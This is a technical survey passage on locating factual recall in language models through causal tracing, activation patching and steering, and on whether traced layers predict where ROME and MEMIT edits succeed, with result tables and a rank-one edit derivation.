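In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether amplifying a component that helps recall improves recall further. They used four Qwen-3 models, which had to extract facts from conversations, store them and answer questions later. Because the software supplied the stored facts to the model, the experiment doesn't measure recall of facts from training, but it does show how amplification can behave.

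The experiment used transcoders, small networks that split an MLP layer's computation into many separate features. It applied multipliers from 0 to 10 to the features that contributed most to extracting facts and answering questions. The table shows the share of facts recalled.

| Factor | 0.6B parameters | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 54.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| 0 | 53.6% | 79.4% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
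| 2 | 53.2% | 83.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

Only the 8B model recalled more facts at every factor above 1, and its gains were at most 3.2 percentage points. Although it recalled more facts at a factor of 10, its accuracy on the final questions fell from 57.4% to 56.2%. In the 4B model, recall collapsed at a factor of 5 and recovered at 10, so testing either factor alone would have been misleading.

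Scaling random features changed the results by less than one percentage point at every model size, so the collapse wasn't a general response to amplification. The recovery at a factor of 10 is harder to explain. It occurs in all three of the other models, two of which had fallen to exactly 21.8%, so the factor of 5 may have disrupted the format of their output more than their recall of facts. Mao and colleagues conclude that amplification works only where the relevant features are concentrated and well developed.

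Removing the features had equally uneven effects, cutting recall by 66 points in the 8B model but raising it by almost 5 in the 14B model. Mao and colleagues think recall is distributed over more features in the larger model.

### When a patch from the wrong fact works

Patching in an activation can restore the right answer even when the activation doesn't contain that answer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries, always using sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never produced the capital when given "- Capital of X:".

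They ran the failing prompt and replaced the residual stream at its last token with a state from the last token of another prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers when they made the replacement before the layer shown.

| Source of the state | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is", same country | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 77.9% |
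| The same sentence, different country | 94.8% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 70.1% |
| "The currency of X is" | 94.8% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 89.5% | 73.4% | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of equal length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A state from a prompt about another country restored the right capital almost as often as one from a prompt about the same country. The other country's state can't have carried that capital, but the failing prompt still named the right country, and attention at the last token could read from that name after the patch. The inserted state apparently set up the last position to retrieve an answer, and the vectors for the country named in the failing prompt determined which one.

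At layer 0, the state is only the embedding of "is", so the patch amounts to replacing the colon with that word, which is why every source except the random vector gives 94.8%. By layer 6, the weather sentence no longer works as a source, while prompts that name a country still do. This may be because the weather sentence names no country, but it also lacks the structure "the … of …". A sentence with that structure and no country would be a cleaner control.

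To isolate the useful part of the state, Jang and colleagues subtracted the state for "The value of X:" from the state for "The value of X is". Adding the resulting vector to the failing prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 92.1%, although neither phrase mentions capitals. Patching at the country's name left accuracy at 0 in every layer from 0 to 6. Both prompts contain the same intact name, so a patch there had little to restore, and its failure doesn't show that the name is unimportant.

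How much the source matters varies between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered the failing prompt correctly 60.3% of the time, and even the weather state raised this to at least 98.9% in all seven layers. The facts were also new to the models and learned in a single wording, which may have made retrieval unusually sensitive to the last token.

In causal tracing, noise damages the name, so the receiving run can't easily supply the missing fact, and a patch from a different fact should fail. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, patching Expert 69 raised the logit difference by 0.463 when the patch came from the same fact and changed it by −0.032 when it came from another, so the patch was specific to the fact. Jang and colleagues' experiment used random vectors, a weaker control that tests whether any vector of the right length would have the same effect.

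### Injecting once or at every layer

After a single injection, later layers may undo the change when they recompute their outputs. Reinserting the activation after each later block can prevent this. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares the two methods on changing present-tense verbs to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model.

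Each prompt gave worked examples followed by a word to convert. The researchers corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples. They then inserted the last token's vector from the correct run into the corrupted run, either after a single block (block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama) or after that block and every later one. Each inserted vector came from the matching block of the correct run.

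The repeated patch produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The single patch achieved 1.4% of the repeated patch's gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama. The single patch likely had little effect because the shuffled examples remained at the earlier positions, where later attention layers could read them again.

A large gap is partly to be expected, because the repeated patch ends by replacing the vector from which the model computes the next token, so it must reproduce the correct run's prediction for that token. Replacing only this final vector would do the same. The result therefore shows that the vector after block 7 or 8 wasn't sufficient, but not that each later insertion mattered.

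Repeated injection at a landmark's name wouldn't guarantee the right answer, because the model predicts the city at a different token. If it did work, the success couldn't be attributed to the first patched layer alone, since the later insertions would also supply whatever the clean run had computed by those layers. Locking avoids this problem by repeating the same early vector, which contains nothing from later layers.

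Shih and colleagues also tried steering, which adds an average task vector to the residual stream once. At the strength they had selected on other prompts, steering achieved 54% of the repeated patch's gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. At that strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and corrupted states at the same block in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the length of that difference, steering achieved only 0.7% of the repeated patch's gain in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama.

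Because the residual stream is a sum, an added vector remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Injecting a very long vector once can therefore resemble injecting a vector repeatedly. In a further test on two models and four word tasks, Shih and colleagues subtracted the added vector at a later layer. Subtracting it early removed the task-specific effect, and much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it late in the network. The models had evidently not converted the added vector into a lasting state of their own within a few layers.

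They also compared the vectors with others of equal length. In Llama, vectors for other tasks and other comparison directions had effects between −32% and 8.5%, so the direction of the original vector mattered. In Qwen, three such directions had effects of 61–67%, more than the vector for the task itself, while a random one had an effect of 17.5%. If the random vector had been the only control in Qwen, the task vector would have wrongly looked specific.

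A single small edit can be enough to change a model's output when later computation reads the edited position. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of the vector at one written state without changing the visible text. The next state matched the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When they also changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited state rather than copying a finished answer from it.

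A similar test could show what a patch at an entity's name carries. An experimenter could insert Angela Merkel's vector into prompts that ask for a person's native language, profession and place of birth. If the model answers each question correctly for Merkel, the vector identifies her or contains several facts about her. If the model answers "German" every time, the vector probably carries little more than that answer.

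## Whether the chosen layer holds up across wordings, models and edits

If patching finds where a model recalls a fact, the result should hold outside the experiment that produced it. Patching should identify the same layer when the fact is reworded, and similar models should show a similar pattern. Editing the model's weights should also work best at that layer. Meng and colleagues relied on this last expectation when they used causal traces to choose which layers to edit.

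### The same fact in other words

In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a tool for tracing and editing one fact at a time. They traced two facts in GPT-2 XL, each in three wordings.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
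| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The six average about 16, between the peaks at layers 15 and 17 that Meng and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts. Benz and colleagues likewise conclude that the traces converge on a region of the model but don't reliably identify one layer.

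Six prompts are too few to estimate how much the layer usually varies. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts, but don't say how many. They also don't report repeating a trace on the same prompt with new noise. If a fact's curve is nearly flat between layers 12 and 20, new noise could shift its peak as much as rewording the prompt does. Whether the shift comes from wording or noise, one trace of one prompt is a poor basis for choosing a layer.

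Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", but one traces to layer 16 and the other to layer 20. In GPT-2 XL, a token can't affect the positions before it, so the clean vectors at the name are identical in both prompts at every layer. The model therefore can't have looked up "Paris" at the name in different layers. The difference must come from how the model uses the name at later tokens, or from the noise.

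A prompt's wording can also hint at the answer. When Benz and colleagues converted the residual stream into vocabulary scores, "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 3 in the two prompts that end in "downtown", but not that early in the third. They suspect that the model associates "downtown" with "Seattle" directly, so the three prompts may not test quite the same recall.

Changing the form of a question can move the peak much further. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that GPT-J had learned, each expressed as a formula, a description in words or an instance. The effect peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13–15 for instances. It was strongest at the last subject token for all three forms. However, applying a rule to an instance is a different task from stating it, so this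 result is only weak evidence about simple paraphrases.

### The same method in other models

Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts in each of 17 models, using noise of three standard deviations. Most GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar effect of early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. In the smaller of these models, this effect was larger than that of the MLP layers.

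They then restored a clean vector and severed the layers where each effect was most concentrated by holding those layers' outputs at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

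By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP layers as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked layer. So they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention outputs reduced this count substantially in most Qwen models.

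Meng and colleagues explained a similar discrepancy in GPT-J by proposing that early attention assembles the name before MLP layers look up the fact. This would fit all three results, but early attention must also contribute something else, because Choe and colleagues found the same strong early attention effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 100 prompts with one-token subjects, which need no assembly.

The division between model families also has exceptions. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect too. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention had no clear effect at the subject, but deleting early attention outputs did have one. Choe and colleagues compared MLP layer size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary, but none of these explained the pattern.

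Further training can move the peak even when the architecture stays the same. *Moir* (2026), an editing-method paper, traced three architectures before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In Qwen3, the peak at the last subject token moved from layer 8 to layer 14. The traces used only 100 prompts, so the exact shift is uncertain, but a layer chosen on a base model needs to be checked on its tuned version.

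A larger change in training weakened the early site but did not remove it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two ordinary models with two that fill in masked words, LLaDA and Dream. The models were matched in size and number of layers. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen's weights. The early MLP site appeared in all four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where early attention came second, so the finding about Qwen varies between studies.

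Average recovery in the table is highest at that site. The study divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability that the clean run assigned to the answer.

| Model | Least confident third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B (masked) | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B (masked) | 33.6% | 52.6% |

Confidence affects the height of the peak, so the study also compared facts for which the paired models had nearly equal confidence. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. The study concludes that masked models spread recall over more layers and positions. This is plausible because each token in these models can attend to all the others, including later ones. But noise can also spread in both directions, so patching in a single clean vector might have less effect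 even if recall were as concentrated as in LLaMA and Qwen.

### How a rank-one edit changes a fact

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. The layer's last step multiplies an inner vector k, called the key, by W to produce the output Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the key at the last subject token identifies the subject and the output encodes the subject's properties.

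To move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the method works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the name in several contexts and averages the keys at the last subject token. The result is k*.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model predict "Rome" when the layer produces it at that token.
3. It replaces W with a matrix W′ that maps k* to v* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

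The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* makes the fraction equal 1, so the output is Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. For any other key k, the output changes by the same vector, v* − Wk*, multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0). A key of (0, 1) gives s = 0, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output for that key. A key of (0.6, 0.8) gives s = 0.6, so a subject with that key receives 60% of the change. The edit has rank one because it can only add multiples of a single vector to the layer's output.

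The edit replaces the layer's old output for the Eiffel Tower, Wk*, with v*. The formula doesn't require Wk* to contain "Paris", so a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer held the original fact, unless edits fail at layers that didn't hold it.

### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's trace predicts where an edit will work. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. Their main measure was the rewrite score:

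rewrite score = (P_after(false) − P_before(false)) / (1 − P_before(false))

The score is the gain in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible gain. For example, if an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95 for a prompt about a university in Madrid, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 95%.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

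Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in edit success each factor explains.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edit layer is known, the trace adds only 0.1 percentage points.

The figure for the edit layer probably depends heavily on the contrast between the last layer and all the others. Scores at the other layers were above 96%, which left little variation for the trace to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts leave more room for variation. When Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with these prompts, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success. The trace alone explained 0.1%, and adding it to the layer raised the total to 30.3%. Scores near the ceiling therefore can't be the only reason the trace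 explained so little.

A diffuse spread of information across layers can't explain the result either. Among the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the trace raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of questions, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

### Four variants of the editing task

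Causal tracing and ordinary editing might disagree simply because tracing restores a true answer, while an edit inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column shows the most that the trace added to the edit layer with any of these methods.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest gain in explained variance |
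|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Predict a false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Predict what the model answered under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Predict the true answer when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target. Fact amplification has the same target but a clean input, so the noise seems to explain the closer match between editing and tracing. Even then, the gain appeared only with fine-tuning, and was below one point with ROME and MEMIT.

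Fact forcing has little practical use, since there is no need for a model to recognize a landmark from a noisy embedding. But it supports the view that a patching result describes only the intervention used, because the trace predicted an edit's success slightly better when the edit resembled the trace. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace.

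*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up studies that found the same weak relation in more models, and proposes using gradients instead to choose the layer.

### Editing over a fact that the model still recalls

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can succeed at layers with weak traces because an edit at one layer can override information from others. Suppose layers 5 to 9 add 5 to the logit of "Paris", and an edit at layer 17 adds 12 to the logit of "Rome". The model then answers "Rome" even though layers 5 to 9 still look up "Paris". An edit below layer 5 could also work if later layers don't cancel what it adds.

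Hase and colleagues write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a fact could sit in any of several middle layers, but it extends the range to most of the model. Hase and colleagues also see a problem for this idea, because rearranging a model's layers usually damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. An edit may avoid this problem because gradient descent fits v* to the layers above the chosen one.

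Benz and colleagues' edit of Elon Musk's birthplace fits this explanation. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, the first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

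The trace for this fact pointed to layer 7, and editing there gave broadly similar results. In this one example, then, the edit did not have to be made at the traced layer.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used MEMIT to edit Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then used the same unchanged transcoder to compare the model's internal features before and after the edit. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. The features that disappeared were mainly at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model had prepared the answer "Paris" before the edit.

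Features for Paris vanished mainly at the end of the prompt. This fits an override better than the replacement of a separate "Paris" feature in the edited layers, which should also have removed features for Paris at the landmark's name. However, the transcoder describes the edited model less accurately than the original, so it may have missed some changes at the name. A score for how much of the computation its features capture fell by about 0.3 in the median edit.

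Hochman and colleagues found that recall usually takes several steps. This may be another reason for the mismatch, since a trace that points to one layer describes only part of the process.

### An edit through an inactive pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a more specific explanation: an edit may switch on a pathway that the model normally doesn't use. Its toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is

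y = 0·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so only the third unit carries x to the output.

Patching only along the direction (1, −1, 0), which mixes the first two units, gives the receiving run the same value of h₁ − h₂ as the other run while changing the hidden vector as little as possible. If the receiving run has an input of 1 and the other run has an input of 5, h₁ − h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to the first unit and subtracts 2 from the second.

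| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, first unit patched | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 1, second unit patched | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 1, mixed direction patched | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture works because the first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

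The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction in the inner activations of one MLP layer and patched along it at the last subject token, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in the Colosseum's city. The patches often changed the answer, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero. Replacing the layer's entire inner activation also did almost nothing. Patching the layer could therefore change the model's answer even though the layer did not normally supply the fact.

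Every patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit. Let u be the layer's inner activation at the last subject token, d the patched direction and p the amount added along it. The patch changes the layer's output from Wu to

W(u + p·d) = Wu + p·Wd

Now add to W the matrix a·bᵀ, with a = p·Wd and any b for which bᵀu = 1. The edited layer's output is

(W + a·bᵀ)u = Wu + a = Wu + p·Wd

which is the same as with the patch. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, so the researchers also tested it in the model. Its effect on the predictions differed negligibly from that of the patch.

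This proves that a rank-one edit can change a fact by modifying a layer that doesn't store it, which is what Hase and colleagues' results seemed to require. It doesn't prove that ROME's edits usually work this way, since ROME finds its new output without searching for such a patch. The inactive pathway is also compatible with an override, since the pathway explains how a layer that had no part in recall can produce the new answer, and the override explains why the model gives that answer instead of the original.

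### Average traces as a guide

Hase and colleagues' results are compatible with using causal traces averaged over many facts to choose a range of layers, even though single-fact traces don't predict edit success. When they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, the trace alone explained about 10% of the variance in edit success, but it added only about 3 percentage points once the layer was known. Most of its predictive power therefore came from differences between layers rather than between individual facts. Hase and colleagues also recommend editing an early-to-middle layer, which agrees with the averaged traces. For ordinary edits with ROME, however, nearly every layer worked, so success at the traced layer is weak evidence for choosing that layer.

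Friedman and Song compared eight bands of layers in Gemma-2-2B by applying MEMIT to the same 1,000 CounterFact facts in each, so no band had easier facts. They chose layers 3 to 10, where average traces showed the largest gap between severing the MLP outputs and severing the attention outputs. This gives some support to using averaged traces as a guide to where to edit, but eight bands in one model can't establish how closely tracing and editing agree. The comparison also can't test the traces of single facts.

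*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides the closest comparison between average tracing effects and the success of edits. It moved a four-layer editing window through each masked model. In LLaDA, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.98, though neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, which smooths both curves and makes a high correlation easier to reach than with independent points. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits continued to succeed in later layers. The LLaDA result therefore supports using average traces, but the Dream result fits the explanation that an edit can override recall from many places.

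The average tracing effect can also peak at one token when edits work better at another. In DiffuGPT-m, a small masked model from the same study, the effect peaked at the first subject token. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

For models that answer questions about images, editing layers selected by causal tracing worked only slightly better than simply editing the last three. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two choices on Gemma3, where edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in the traced layers and 94.8% in the last three. The traced layers scored about 4 points higher on one measure of generalization but about 2 points lower on a measure of how well the edit preserved other knowledge.

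Testing edits directly avoids the need to infer the best layer from a trace. For its main experiments, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tried every four-layer window on 500 held-out facts. The best windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA-3, 7–10 in Qwen2.5 and 4–7 in both masked models. One of the masked models, Dream, had a best window three layers lower than Qwen2.5's, although its training started from Qwen2.5's weights.
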